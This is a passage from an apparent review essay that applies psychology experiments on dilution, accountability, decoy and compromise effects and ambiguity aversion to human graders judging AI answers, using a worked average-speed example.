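In a second study, Madsen and colleagues varied which witness was reliable and asked people to estimate how convinced a jury would be. When a reliable witness reported the threats, the estimate fell from 72% to 64% after an unreliable witness described the clothes. When they swapped the witnesses, they found no dilution. They suggest that irrelevant information dilutes more when it comes from an unreliable source. But in the swapped version, the unreliable witness's report of the threats had already lowered the estimate from 64% to 56%, so there was little incriminating evidence left to dilute.

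Both sides are probably partly right. Telling people that some of the information may be useless appears to reduce dilution at least some of the time, but people still dilute when they have little reason to assume that everything is relevant. Madsen and colleagues did not make anyone accountable, so their results bear on why dilution happens, not on whether accountability increases it.

### Auditors

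Auditors are a better comparison for graders than students are. They judge other people's work for a living, they get a lot of irrelevant information, and a superior reviews what they write.

Auditors also give less extreme ratings of risk when irrelevant facts accompany the relevant ones. Hackenbrack first found this for fraud risk in 1992, and *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) reviews the research. *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments* (Perry, 2015) found the same effect in a survey of 149 auditors and other accounting professionals, who judged the risk that a client's accounts contained errors. Irrelevant information lowered initially high ratings and raised initially low ones.

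The evidence that accountability makes auditors dilute more is much weaker. Hoffman and Patton (1997), in *Accountability, the dilution effect, and conservatism in auditors' fraud judgments*, and Glover, in another experiment that year, expected this effect but found that auditors diluted about as much whether they were accountable or not. But Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006), in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, found that accountability affected both how often and how much a sample of internal auditors diluted. How high up the organization the auditors had to report made no significant difference.

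One possible reason for the null results is that auditors always expect someone to review their work. Promising them anonymity for half an hour may not undo a habit of several years, in which case the "unaccountable" group still felt accountable. If so, regular graders whose supervisors already check their work might also respond less to an extra demand for justification than the 1989 students did. But the student result may also have been partly luck. Two null results from professionals should lower confidence that accountability reliably amplifies dilution.

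Time pressure and experience have clearer effects. Glover found that time pressure reduced dilution, presumably because hurried auditors concentrated on the facts that mattered most. Shelton found in 1999 that irrelevant information swayed senior auditors (a fairly junior rank) but not partners and experienced managers.

Checklists can strengthen the dilution effect. In *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, Wood had 140 senior auditors from four large firms assess the fraud risk of a fictional textbook publisher. Those who used a list of warning signs lowered their assessments more in response to irrelevant facts than those who worked without one. Wood's explanation is that the list encourages auditors to compare the client with a picture of a typical fraudulent firm, so they count anything that isn't on the list as a mismatch, even the client's choice of paid holidays.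 Many AI developers give their graders guidelines with lists of typical errors, and those lists might have a similar effect.

Eilifsen and colleagues tested a remedy for dilution. Auditors judged a client's fraud risk from relevant facts, then judged it again after seeing irrelevant ones. Some worked with probabilities and others with frequencies, meaning how many clients out of a group would turn out to be fraudulent. Using frequencies reduced dilution but did not eliminate it. The benefit was largest when the irrelevant facts made the client look good. A dishonest manager would want an auditor to see such facts, and they are the closest thing in this research to polish in an AI answer.

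Auditors may respond to a client's manner as well as to facts about the client. *Interpersonal Affect, Accountability and Experience in Auditor Fraud Risk Judgments*, a 2019 study of professional auditors, found that those who liked a client's managers more thought fraud less likely. Accountability changed this only among auditors experienced in judging fraud risk.

### A grader who has found the mistake

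In the average-speed problem from earlier, the polished answer gives 45 km/h and the plain one gives the correct 40. If a grader divides 120 by 3 and sees that 45 is impossible, headings are unlikely to change their mind. The calculation settles the question, whereas Robert's study hours are only a clue to his grades, so tennis can still seem important.

Dilution becomes a risk when the grader has good evidence but not a proof. The grader might notice that the car spends more time at the slower speed, suspect that a simple average can't be right, and put the chance that 45 is correct at 10%. The grader might then see that the answer restates the problem and conclude that the writer must have understood the question, or see a formula and conclude that the method is probably a standard one. An accountable grader who wants to comment on everything would be more inclined to think like this, just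 as the accountable students were more inclined to find meaning in Robert's dating history.

If the grader averages in three such features at 50% each, the chance rises to 40%. What happens next depends on the kind of verdict:

- If the grader marks answers right or wrong and goes with whichever is likelier, the polished answer still gets marked wrong. Averaging in features at 50% can never bring the total above 50%.
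- If the guidelines say to mark an answer wrong only when at least 80% sure, the verdict changes. The grader was 90% sure that the answer was wrong and is now 60% sure, so it passes.
- If the grader gives a score, the wrong answer gets a better one than it deserves.
- If the grader chooses between the two answers, the plain one should still win, by a smaller margin.

So dilution by itself mostly makes graders too lenient toward wrong answers without making them prefer those answers. To prefer a wrong answer, a grader also has to count polish in its favor. If each of the three features suggests a 70% chance of being correct, the average is (10 + 70 + 70 + 70) / 4 = 55%, and the grader prefers 45 km/h. This is plausible, since people in public comparisons lean slightly toward longer and tidier answers. But the 1989 experiment didn't test it, because people considered the experiment's irrelevant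 facts worthless.

Dilution also lowers the scores of correct answers. If the evidence makes a polished answer 90% likely to be correct, the same three neutral features lower the grader's estimate to 60%. An accountable grader would then be harsher on a good answer than an unaccountable one. The gap between a correct and a wrong answer with equal polish also shrinks, from 80 points to 20, so a developer who trains a model on these scores rewards correctness much less.

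Accountability could also make a grader harsher for good reasons. Accountable students made more extreme predictions when several pieces of evidence pointed the same way. A grader who suspects the formula, and then finds that the total time doesn't fit either, has two reasons to reject the answer. The experiment suggests that an accountable grader would give the second reason more weight than an unaccountable one would.

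Some graders might even hold the polish against the answer. One of the students interpreted Robert's cheerfulness as a fault, and a grader could similarly decide that the headings are a bluff. If similarity drives dilution, how graders react to polish should depend on their experience. A polished mistake won't look like a typical wrong answer to graders who associate headings and formulas with correct answers, but it may look exactly like one to graders who have seen a lot of confident nonsense from AI models.

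Graders have less reason than the 1989 students to think that every detail matters, because they know that a model wrote the answer and that nobody picked its headings as clues to whether it is correct. But developers who ask for comments on structure, tone and completeness in their guidelines imply that these should count toward the verdict. Developers could ask about correctness separately and tell graders that layout has no bearing on it, which is close to the warning that Igou and Bless found effective. Asking for the verdict on correctness first might also help, but only if graders can't revise it later. The auditors in the frequency experiments had already recorded a judgment based on the relevant facts alone, and irrelevant details still weakened their later judgment.

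All of this concerns graders who have already noticed something wrong. The students in the 1989 experiment were given every relevant fact, so the experiment doesn't show whether accountability makes people look for evidence they don't yet have, such as the total time of the trip. That effect may well matter more than dilution. Suppose 40 out of 100 unaccountable graders check the total time and reject 45 km/h, the rest approve it, and accountability raises the number who check to 60. Dilution would have to change the minds of more than a third of those 60 for accountability to do net harm. That seems unlikely for an error this clear, but more plausible for a subtle flaw in a long legal or medical answer, where checking yields a suspicion more often than a proof.

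## Choosing among several answers: the attraction and compromise experiments

When graders compare three or more answers, their judgment of one can depend on which others are shown with it. Psychologists have found two such effects in people choosing products. In the attraction effect, people choose an option more often when a third option is added that is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than its rival. In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one. Simonson predicted that accountability would strengthen both effects. In his experiments, students chose products either confidentially or knowing they might have to justify their choices to the class.

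### Beers, calculators and apartments

Simonson described each product with two numbers. One six-pack of beer cost $1.90 and had a quality rating of 65, and another cost $2.80 and had a rating of 75. The better choice depends on whether the buyer thinks ten more points of quality are worth another 90 cents.

Some students saw only these two beers. A second group also saw a $3.10 beer rated 75. It is clearly worse than the $2.80 beer, which has the same rating and costs less, but not clearly worse than the $1.90 beer, which has a lower rating. A third group saw the original two and a $2.20 beer rated 65, which is clearly worse than only the $1.90 beer. Researchers call the added option a decoy and the option that clearly beats it the target.

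A decoy that nobody should want gives people no reason to change their minds about the other two options. The attraction effect violates the assumption, made by most theories of choice, that adding an option can't raise the share of people who pick an existing one.

To test the compromise effect, Simonson used products that can't be ranked so easily. His five calculators ranged from one with 8 functions and a 1% chance of needing repair within two years to one with 40 functions and a 9% chance. Each student saw three neighboring calculators. Among students who saw the 16-function calculator in the middle, 48% chose it, compared with 26% of those who saw it at the end.

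In the apartment test, students chose between an apartment 11 miles away in very good condition and one 6 miles away in worse condition. The share choosing the 6-mile apartment rose from 50% to 66% when students also read about one that they could not rent, which was 1 mile away and in even worse condition. Across all the products in these tests, being the middle option raised a product's share by an average of 17.5 percentage points.

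### Why the audience's unknown tastes matter

Simonson suggests that people who aren't sure what they want choose the option with the best reasons behind it. When they face an audience, those reasons must persuade other people too. A student who tells the class "I care more about price than quality" may be talking to classmates who care about quality. But everyone can agree that the $2.80 beer is a better buy than the $3.10 one, whatever their tastes. That is true and easy to defend, but it doesn't show whether the $2.80 beer is better than the $1.90 one.

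People also judge choices without hearing the reasons for them, so a student may expect the class to notice the most obvious thing about the set of beers, which is that one clearly beats another.

The middle option is attractive for a different reason. A student who doesn't know which end of the range the audience prefers can choose the middle and not be very far from either. The middle option isn't the best at anything, which could make it hard to defend, but Simonson expected its safety to matter more.

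To see how people reached these choices, he had 21 graduate students think aloud. One student, who was choosing a supermarket, had earlier rated the importance of distance at 10 and of variety at 4. This student first picked the closest store, A, but switched to C after noticing that C was half a mile closer than B and had more items. The comparison showed only that C was better than B, and nothing about A had changed.

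These choices seem to involve some thought. Students talked for longer, and were more likely to mention both pros and cons, when they chose a middle option or when they chose a target without starting from the view that one feature mattered more. Simonson concludes that when weighing the features doesn't settle the choice, people use the relation between the options to break the tie. If so, making people think harder won't necessarily help.

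### What accountability did to each effect

In a pilot study with 147 students, accountability significantly strengthened both effects. The main study, with 372 students at three universities, confirmed this only for the attraction effect.

The table gives the share of students in the main study who chose each beer and car.

| Product | Students | Decoy worse than the rival | No decoy | Decoy worse than this product |
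|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 beer, quality 65 | Not accountable | 26% | 36% | 42% |
| | Accountable | 11% | 27% | 44% |
| $2.80 beer, quality 75 | Not accountable | 57% | 64% | 67% |
| | Accountable | 53% | 73% | 87% |
| Car, ride quality 83, 24 mpg | Not accountable | 29% | 33% | 59% |
| | Accountable | 17% | 44% | 65% |
| Car, ride quality 73, 33 mpg | Not accountable | 31% | 67% | 69% |
| | Accountable | 34% | 56% | 83% |

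Moving the decoy from the rival's side to the cheap beer's side raised the cheap beer's share by 16 percentage points among unaccountable students and by 33 among accountable ones. Across the four products, the average swing was about 17 points larger under accountability. Because one beer's gain is nearly equal to the other's loss, and the same is true of the two cars, the four results are closer to two independent tests than four.

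Simonson summarized these choices with a statistical model that gives every option a score:

score = 0.82·U + 1.17·D + 0.44·D·A

U measures how well the option fits the importance the student gave to each feature. D is 1 if the option beats a decoy, A is 1 if the student is accountable, and each is otherwise 0. Adding s to an option's score multiplies the odds of choosing it over a given rival by e^s. Beating a decoy therefore multiplied the odds by 3.2 for unaccountable students (e^1.17) and by 5.0 for accountable ones (e^1.61).

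The extra 0.44 has a standard error of 0.19. It is statistically significant, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.8.

In the same kind of model, the coefficient for being the middle option is 0.63, which means that being in the middle roughly doubled the odds of being chosen. Accountability added 0.05, with a standard error of 0.11, so it made no detectable difference. In the shares, too, accountability increased the gain from being in the middle by an average of only 2.6 points, all of it due to two of the three mouthwashes. The average for the other nine products was slightly negative.

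Simonson attributes the missing overall result to a weaker accountability manipulation at the two universities other than his own. At his own, accountability significantly strengthened the compromise effect. His explanation is plausible, but it relies on splitting the data after accountability had shown almost no effect on compromise choices in the full sample. The same instructions were also strong enough to increase the attraction effect in the full sample. And if accountability had a clear effect at one university but almost none across all three, its effect at the other two must have been close to zero or even in the opposite direction.

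The beer results also suggest that accountable students guessed how the class would judge their choices. When the better beer was the target, 87% of them chose it, compared with 67% of unaccountable students. When the cheaper beer was the target, the shares were nearly equal (44% and 42%). Simonson suspects that accountable students thought choosing the better beer would make a better impression. A grader could similarly guess that reviewers like thorough-looking answers.

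### Avoiding criticism and having a defense

In a second study, Simonson asked 100 psychology students to predict how a marketing class would react to each choice. They expected the class to criticize a choice less if the product beat a decoy or was the middle option, but they thought a choice would be easier to justify only if the product beat a decoy.

When he asked whom they would be more likely to criticize, 65 named a student who tends to avoid middle options and 35 named one who tends to choose them. Their complaints about the second student included "wishy washy" and "settling for mediocrity".

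Kramer, Maimaran and Simonson (2012), in *Asymmetric option effects on ease of choice criticism and defense*, found a similar split. They had 49 students rate, from 1 to 10, either how easily they could criticize another student's choice or how easily they could defend their own. The students rated extreme options easier to criticize than middle ones (5.89 against 4.17) but about equally easy to defend (6.89 against 7.34, a difference that could be due to chance).

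Their explanation is that critics usually don't know the chooser's tastes, so they appeal to general norms, such as avoiding extremes. People defending themselves can justify almost any choice by appealing to their own tastes and circumstances.

When the question is whether an answer is correct, a reviewer won't accept "I just like this one" from a grader, so graders also have to appeal to norms, in their case the guidelines. If the guidelines tell graders to prefer answers that are complete but concise, they nearly describe the middle option. That option could therefore be easier to defend in grading than it was in Simonson's classroom. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to dismiss the compromise effect for graders just because the main study found no amplification.

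### Accountability in hiring decisions and job choices

Later experiments on accountability and decoys mostly support Simonson's findings. In *Context effects on group-based employee selection decisions* (2006), people working alone or in groups chose between job candidates. The decoy influenced their choices only when they knew they would have to justify how they reached their decision.

In *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013) asked 242 business students to choose among three jobs or three job candidates. They told the accountable students that they would have to write a short essay about how they decided, that a graduate student would evaluate it, and that some of them would be interviewed. A grader who has to write comments for a supervisor is in a similar position.

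In the control group, 68% of students chose the target, compared with 76% in the accountable group. The difference was not significant. All of the increase came from the choice of candidates, where the share rose from 66% to 83%. In the choice of jobs, it was about 70% in both groups.

The two experiments agree more closely than this apparent failure to replicate Simonson suggests, because he used a different measure. His 17 points compare an option's share when it is the target with its share when its rival is the target. On that measure, the decoy effect in the 2013 experiment was 37.5 points without accountability and 52.5 with it, a difference of 15 points, which is close to his. The newer experiment had too few people to distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

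In their essays, 38% of accountable students pointed out that the decoy was clearly worse than the target, compared with 15% of the control group. Across the whole experiment, 52 of the 53 people who pointed this out had chosen the target, compared with about half of everyone else. However, students wrote the essays after choosing, so some may have come up with the argument only when they had to explain themselves. Accountable students also wrote more, which made them more likely to mention any given point.

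Connolly and colleagues had a third group read a warning that they might later regret their choice, and only 41% chose the target. The researchers think that people accept a weak argument when it only has to satisfy someone else, but look at it more critically when they imagine living with the result. If so, a simple remedy for graders might be to remind them that they may later find out they approved a wrong answer.

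But the evidence for this remedy is weak. *Revisiting the decoy effect* (Xiao, 2021) repeated an earlier experiment by the same researchers, which had also found that the warning helped. The repeat found a much smaller decoy effect and not enough evidence that the warning reduced it. It didn't retest accountability.

### Products that people can see or taste

Nearly all of these experiments describe each option with two numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, tested in 38 studies whether the attraction effect still occurs without those numbers, and mostly did not find it.

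In one study, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tasted a watered-down grape. The watered-down version should have made the normal grape more attractive, but the normal grape's share fell from 53% to 39%, a drop that narrowly missed significance. None of the 19 studies in this first series, which covered choices among things such as fruit, hotel rooms and films, produced an attraction effect.

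The researchers also presented the same options in different ways. When they gave the picture quality of televisions as a number, adding a decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57%. When they showed quality with a photo, the decoy lowered it from 53% to 35%. In a choice of gambles, a decoy doubled the target's share from 14% to 28% when people read the chance of winning as a percentage. When people saw the chance as the shaded part of a wheel, the share barely changed (24% and 26%).

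Describing the restaurants only in words did not restore the attraction effect. The target's share was 47% without a decoy and 49% with one, although an earlier experiment with similar descriptions had reported a large increase.

This matters for graders because an AI answer is much more like a photo or a written description than like a pair of ratings, and graders form their own impressions as they read. A grading form that asks for separate scores for accuracy, clarity and completeness before the final choice may be an exception, because graders then choose from a table much like Simonson's that they have filled in themselves. Frederick and colleagues tested something close to this by having people put their own numbers on what they saw before choosing. They found no attraction effect for gambles and a small one for televisions, where the target's share rose from 34% to 41%.

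Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, had little more success. They tried 91 times to produce the effect, across 23 kinds of product, and found a reliable effect in 11 of those attempts. Chance alone would have produced perhaps five significant results.

In his reply, *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, Simonson argues that nobody should be surprised, because a decoy can't do much when people have stronger reasons to prefer one option or are unlikely to notice that one option clearly beats another. He maintains that the effect is common in properly designed studies and in real life, particularly when price is one of the features.

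Both sides could be right about their own cases. But Simonson's defense limits what his theory predicts for graders, because a grader has to read carefully to notice that one 400-word answer is better than another in every respect, whereas people can see at once that $2.80 is less than $3.10.

The effects can even reverse when the options are described with numbers. In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood had online workers choose between small paid counting jobs that differed in the number of objects to count per round and the number of rounds. Both the attraction and the compromise effect reversed, so that adding a decoy made the target less popular. Choosing paid work is arguably closer to a grader's situation than choosing beer in a classroom.

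Time also seems to matter. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023) let people revise their choices as they thought, and found that the attraction effect was mainly transitory. This is hard to reconcile with the long deliberations that Simonson recorded. Extra thought may help when a task has a best answer, but not when people only have to settle on a preference. If so, graders with enough time and a checkable question should overcome the effect, while those with three minutes may submit their first impression.

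None of this shows how accountable people choose when the options aren't described in numbers. Some of the participants in the 2014 studies were picnickers who filled in a questionnaire for an ice cream bar and had no reason to expect questions about their choices. In the hiring experiment, the decoy worked only on people who expected such questions. So accountability might create an attraction effect where there would otherwise be none, but it would be rash to count on this after so many failures to find the effect.

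### When giving reasons leads people away from the middle

Having to give reasons doesn't always push people toward the safe option. Simonson and Nowlis (2000), in *The role of explanations and need for uniqueness in consumer decision making*, propose that people who explain a decision start choosing between reasons instead of between options. Those with a strong need to feel unique tend to pick unusual reasons, which lead them to unusual choices, such as rejecting the compromise option.

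One limit on this pattern is that being evaluated by others encourages people to conform. Asking for reasons could therefore have opposite effects on some graders, depending on whether they think anyone will read what they write. A grader who likes to stand out may enjoy arguing for the unusual answer in an anonymous comment box, but may prefer the answer nobody will object to if a supervisor reviews the comments.

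The wording of the request may matter too. Kramer and colleagues found that people who first judged how easily they could defend each option became more likely to choose unconventional ones. Judging how easily they could criticize each option had little effect on what people chose.

Sela and Simonson (2025), in *The feeling of preference*, report that people choose the middle option less often when they feel that they have a preference, or ought to be able to form one. People can feel this way without having a preference, and the feeling doesn't necessarily make them more certain of their choice. Graders hired as experts may well feel that they should be able to tell which answer is best. That would make them less likely to choose the middle answer, but it wouldn't make their choice more accurate when they can't check the answers.

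Accountability can push people toward the compromise option or away from it, depending on who they are, what they have to write and who will read it. The compromise result therefore doesn't show that accountable people generally play safe.

### Three answers to the speed problem

Public arenas usually show two answers at a time, so neither effect can arise within a single comparison. Both can arise when a developer asks a grader to rank three or more answers or choose the best of them.

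Suppose the grader sees a third, messy answer alongside the polished 45 km/h and plain 40 km/h answers to the earlier average-speed problem. The messy answer uses the same faulty formula as the polished one and gets the same result, 45 km/h, but is written as one long paragraph.

The polished answer clearly beats the messy one, because it has the same content and is easier to read. The messy answer is harder to read than the plain one but explains more, so it isn't clearly worse to a grader who hasn't done the divisions. This makes the messy answer a decoy for the polished one. The grader can truthfully write that the polished answer presents the same solution more clearly, without addressing whether the car averaged 40.

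Unlike Simonson's decoys, the messy answer can also serve as evidence. A grader may reason that 45 is more likely to be right because two of the three answers give it. If the same model wrote both, they probably share the same mistake, and their agreement is weak evidence. Anyone testing the attraction effect on graders would have to separate it from this tendency to follow the majority.

A more troublesome decoy would contain an extra mistake. Suppose the messy answer says that (30 + 60) / 2 is 46. A careful grader catches this and writes that the polished answer does the arithmetic correctly. The comment is accurate and is about correctness, not layout, but it supports a wrong answer. Of the cases here, this one seems most likely to get past a reviewer, because the grader did check the arithmetic.

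Simonson's figures give a rough idea of how much a decoy could matter if graders reacted to answers as his students reacted to beers and cars. The table applies his odds multipliers, 3.2 and 5.0, to a choice between the polished answer (45) and the plain one (40).

| Chance of picking 45 without a decoy | With a decoy, not accountable | With a decoy, accountable |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no idea which is right) | 76% | 83% |
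| 10% (strong suspicion of the formula) | 26% | 36% |
| 1% (has checked the total time) | 3% | 5% |

These shifts probably overstate the effect on real AI answers, since it often fails to appear outside tables of numbers. The pattern across the rows is more useful. The effect matters only if the grader cannot tell whether 45 or 40 is right, or has not tried to, but can still see that one version of 45 is worse than the other. Once the grader knows that the trip took 3 hours, both answers of 45 are ruled out, and it no longer matters which is worse.

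As with dilution, extra checking could easily outweigh the stronger bias on a question this easy. Suppose again that 40 out of 100 unaccountable graders check the time, and that the other 60 have no idea. With a decoy, about 46 pick the wrong answer. If accountability leads five more graders to check, the number of wrong verdicts stays the same, and any further checking reduces it. On a question in advanced physics that no grader can check, nothing offsets the rise from 76% to 83%.

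The attraction effect favors an answer that has a worse version of itself in the set, whether or not that answer is polished. A badly written answer of 40 would therefore help the plain 40. If a developer samples several answers from one model, the most common conclusion will tend to have the most near-copies, and the best-presented of these will benefit. On problems that the model usually gets wrong, the effect will tend to favor a polished wrong answer.

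The compromise effect needs a different set. Keep the plain 40 and the polished 45, and replace the messy answer with one that goes on for two pages. It discusses speed and velocity, converts everything into meters per second and back, and argues that the faster leg should count for more. Weighting each speed by itself, it arrives at

(30 × 30 + 60 × 60) / (30 + 60) = 50 km/h

The polished answer is now in the middle in length, detail and conclusion. A grader who can't tell which number is right could defend it as thorough without being long-winded. That would be a sensible reason to choose it if all three answers were correct, since readers differ in how much explanation they want. But having a shorter answer and a longer one beside it doesn't make 45 any more correct.

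The evidence that accountability amplifies the compromise effect is weaker. Students in Simonson's experiments favored middle options, but accountability reliably increased this preference only in the pilot and at one university. It seems most likely to do so when graders mainly want to avoid a reviewer's objection, and less likely when they have to argue for their choice in writing.

A developer could avoid much of the problem by having graders mark each answer right or wrong on its own before showing them the others. A grader who sees only the polished 45 might still fail to check it, but can't approve it for being better than the messy one.

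## Preferring known odds: the ambiguity aversion experiments

When people can't tell which option is best, they often choose the one whose odds they know, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. In some experiments it grows stronger when other people will judge the choice. Ambiguity aversion is harder to apply to graders than the attraction effect, because it isn't obvious which of two AI answers has the known odds.

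### Two urns

Daniel Ellsberg described the classic example of ambiguity aversion in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A player names a color, chooses an urn, draws a ball from it, and wins a prize if the color matches.

Betting on the first urn involves only risk, because the player knows that the chance of winning is 50% but not which ball will come out. Betting on the second involves ambiguity, because the player doesn't know the chance either. Most people prefer the first urn.

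On the face of it they have no reason to. Suppose a share r of the balls in the second urn is red, and the player picks a color by tossing a coin. The chance of winning is

½ × r + ½ × (1 − r) = ½

whatever r is. The usual preference also implies contradictory beliefs. Someone who would rather bet on red from the first urn seems to think that fewer than half of the balls in the second are red. But the same person would also rather bet on black from the first urn, and red and black can't both make up less than half.

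### Six explanations and one that worked

Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986), in *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, tested six explanations in five experiments. People who avoid the unknown urn might

- suspect that someone has rigged it against them,
- expect other people to evaluate their choice,
- expect to evaluate it themselves later,
- see no difference between the urns and take the known odds only because they have to choose,
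- dislike uncertainty in general, or
- not be choosing deliberately at all.

Only the factor in the second explanation affected people's choices. The researchers varied how many people watched the decision, and participants were more inclined to take the known odds when the audience was larger. To test the first explanation, the researchers asked people whether anyone could fill the bag in a way that put the player at a disadvantage whichever color they chose. Nobody can, because a mix that is bad for red is good for black.

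*Causes of ambiguity aversion* (Trautmann, Vieider and Wakker, 2008) attributes the audience's effect to fear of blame. A player who loses on the urn with unknown odds may have to explain why they bet on something they knew so little about, whereas a loss on the 50–50 urn is bad luck.

In the first experiment, 41 students chose between two imaginary bags of poker chips. One had 20 red and 20 green chips and paid €15 for a correct guess. The other had an unknown mix and paid €16. Some students first wrote down their name and email address and read that a researcher might contact them to ask for an explanation. Of these, 79% (15 of 19) chose the known odds, compared with 50% (11 of 22) of the students who gave no personal details.

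This is close to the accountability manipulations in the other experiments, but the sample is tiny. Trautmann and colleagues also tested only for an increase. A test for a difference in either direction would have narrowly missed significance.

### When the audience can't tell who lost

The main experiment separated the effects of being watched and being judged. Each of 140 students won one of two DVDs, *About a Boy* or *Catch Me if You Can*. A survey had shown that most students strongly preferred one film to the other, but that an observer couldn't easily guess which one a given student preferred.

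The students assigned a cross to one DVD and a circle to the other, drew a card from one of two stacks, and rolled a die to pick the winning symbol on the card. Cards in the first stack had three crosses and three circles. Cards in the second had anywhere from zero to six crosses, and circles in the remaining places.

Half of the students wrote down in front of the experimenter which DVD they wanted, and the other half kept it to themselves. The experimenter saw every student choose a stack and win a DVD, but could tell only for the first group whether it was the DVD the student wanted. For some students in each group, the stack with unknown odds was 50 cents cheaper. The table shows the share of students who chose the stack with known odds.

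| Price of the unknown odds | Experimenter knew the preferred DVD | Experimenter didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the known odds | 65% | 33% |
| 50 cents cheaper | 43% | 17% |

When the experimenter couldn't recognize a loss, ambiguity aversion disappeared and most students even preferred the unknown stack, perhaps out of curiosity. Regret can't explain the difference between the columns, because students in both groups knew whether they had got the film they wanted. Suspicion is also an unlikely explanation, because the students assigned the symbols themselves and the experimenter had to give away a DVD either way.

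The researchers found another sign of embarrassment when they asked students in the second group afterwards which DVD they had wanted. Among those with a preference, 26 of the 40 who had chosen the unknown odds said they had won the DVD they wanted, which is more than luck would predict. Of the 14 who had chosen the known odds, 8 said the same. The students who chose the unknown odds may have been saving face, but 14 is too few to show that those who chose the known odds behaved any differently.

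In a third experiment, 63 people chose between a bag with known odds and one with unknown odds, knowing that the experimenter would read out their choices and have them draw in front of a small group. This time 73% took the known odds. The half who scored higher on a questionnaire about fear of negative evaluation said they would pay €2.91 more for the known odds than for the unknown ones, and the other half said €1.28 more. The two halves differed less in which bag they chose, and that difference could be due to chance.

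Fear of blame is therefore a good explanation of why an audience strengthens ambiguity aversion, but it is less clear that ambiguity aversion needs an audience. Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti varied the complexity of the gambles and the sophistication of the people, and conclude that the main cause of ambiguity aversion is a specific way of treating unknown probabilities. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, point out that in a typical urn experiment somebody else knows the mix of colors. Many people are reasonably wary of betting against someone who knows more than they do, and may bring this wariness into the laboratory.

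### What the 2022 replication measured

The largest follow-up to the 1986 experiments is a master's thesis, *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986* (Yiu, 2022), which repeated the first experiment and extended two others with 804 Americans recruited online. PCI RR, a service that reviews research plans before anyone collects the data, accepted the plan in June 2022 (*Reducing ambiguity in the psychological understanding of ambiguity avoidance*, 2022). The results seem to have appeared only in the thesis.

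People again avoided ambiguity, though the effect was small (a Cramér's V of 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1). Yiu also found evidence that evaluation by others was one reason (d = 1.41, meaning that two averages were 1.41 standard deviations apart). But regret had about as large an effect (d = 1.43), and suspicion that the bag was rigged had a very large one (h = 2.66), although the original experiments had supported neither explanation.

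The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because the thesis seems to have measured something else. According to Yiu and Feldman's *Reply to decision letter #175*, the question about evaluation by others asked people to rate, from 0 to 6, how justifiable a choice would be to others. A large difference on that scale means that people think known odds are easier to justify, but not that they choose differently when somebody is watching, which the 1986 experiments tested. The regret effect is reported as a distance between averages, so it presumably also comes from ratings.

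The result for suspicion has its own problem, because the instructions told people that the unknown mix was "likely to be distributed in a biased manner against you." Hayley Jach objected in PCI RR's *Stage 1 Review for Revisiting the psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance* that this gives people information about the odds and so makes the bag less ambiguous. It is sensible to avoid a bag that is probably rigged. The effect is also suspiciously large. The measure h compares two percentages and can't exceed 3.14, so 2.66 is roughly the gap between 1% and 99%. Hardly any psychological manipulation changes choices that much, so the result looks more like a check that people had understood the instructions.

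The thesis supports the claim that people believe known odds are easier to defend, which is one step in the argument from blame. The evidence on whether an audience affects choices still comes from the 1986 experiments and the small Dutch ones.

### Confident and hesitant AI answers

Graders have no count of red and black balls for an AI answer, so they have to judge its odds from other things, including how sure it sounds. Models tend to sound sure. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and two models tried to talk quiz-takers into an answer, and the people used hedging words roughly 40% more often than the models. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people thought genuine answers sounded more confident than made-up ones, but made-up ones sounded more confident than refusals to answer, and explaining the refusals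 didn't help.

Hedging makes people think an answer is less likely to be right. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged messages from an AI model that was working on a puzzle with a partner. On average, they rated the correctness of generic messages at 77.6 out of 100 and that of hedged messages at 56.1. They also became better at telling correct messages from incorrect ones, but the researchers had used the correct solution to decide which messages to hedge. When the hedges reflected the model's own uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its errors, ratings still fell (to 61.5) but people showed no similar improvement. So a hedge is useful to a grader only if the model hedges more when it is wrong.

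Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, examined whether tone affects how well people check a model's reasoning. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short story, a model's moral judgment of it, and the model's reasoning. In three quarters of the designs, the researchers planted an error in the reasoning (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail). They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in one version and "definitely" and "without doubt" in another.

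| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with the judgment (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident, but they didn't agree with it or trust it noticeably more. This is worrying for grading, because asking graders whether the tone had persuaded them wouldn't reveal the effect.

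But the first column is hard to interpret. It seems to include the reasoning without planted errors, because people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed cases overall, well above any figure in the table. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound cases. A confident tone may therefore have made people less suspicious of all the reasoning, rather than specifically worse at finding mistakes. Park and colleagues do report that the effect was largest for missing steps, which were also the hardest errors to spot. The result also may not carry over to arithmetic, because moral judgments have no answer key.

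Hedging can also make people less likely to believe a correct answer. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people estimate how likely a factual claim was to be true, read an AI answer, and then revise their estimate. In other rounds, the participants did the same with opinions. The answers to the factual questions were always correct, though nobody told the participants this. Some were hesitant ("I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro"), some plain, and some emphatic.

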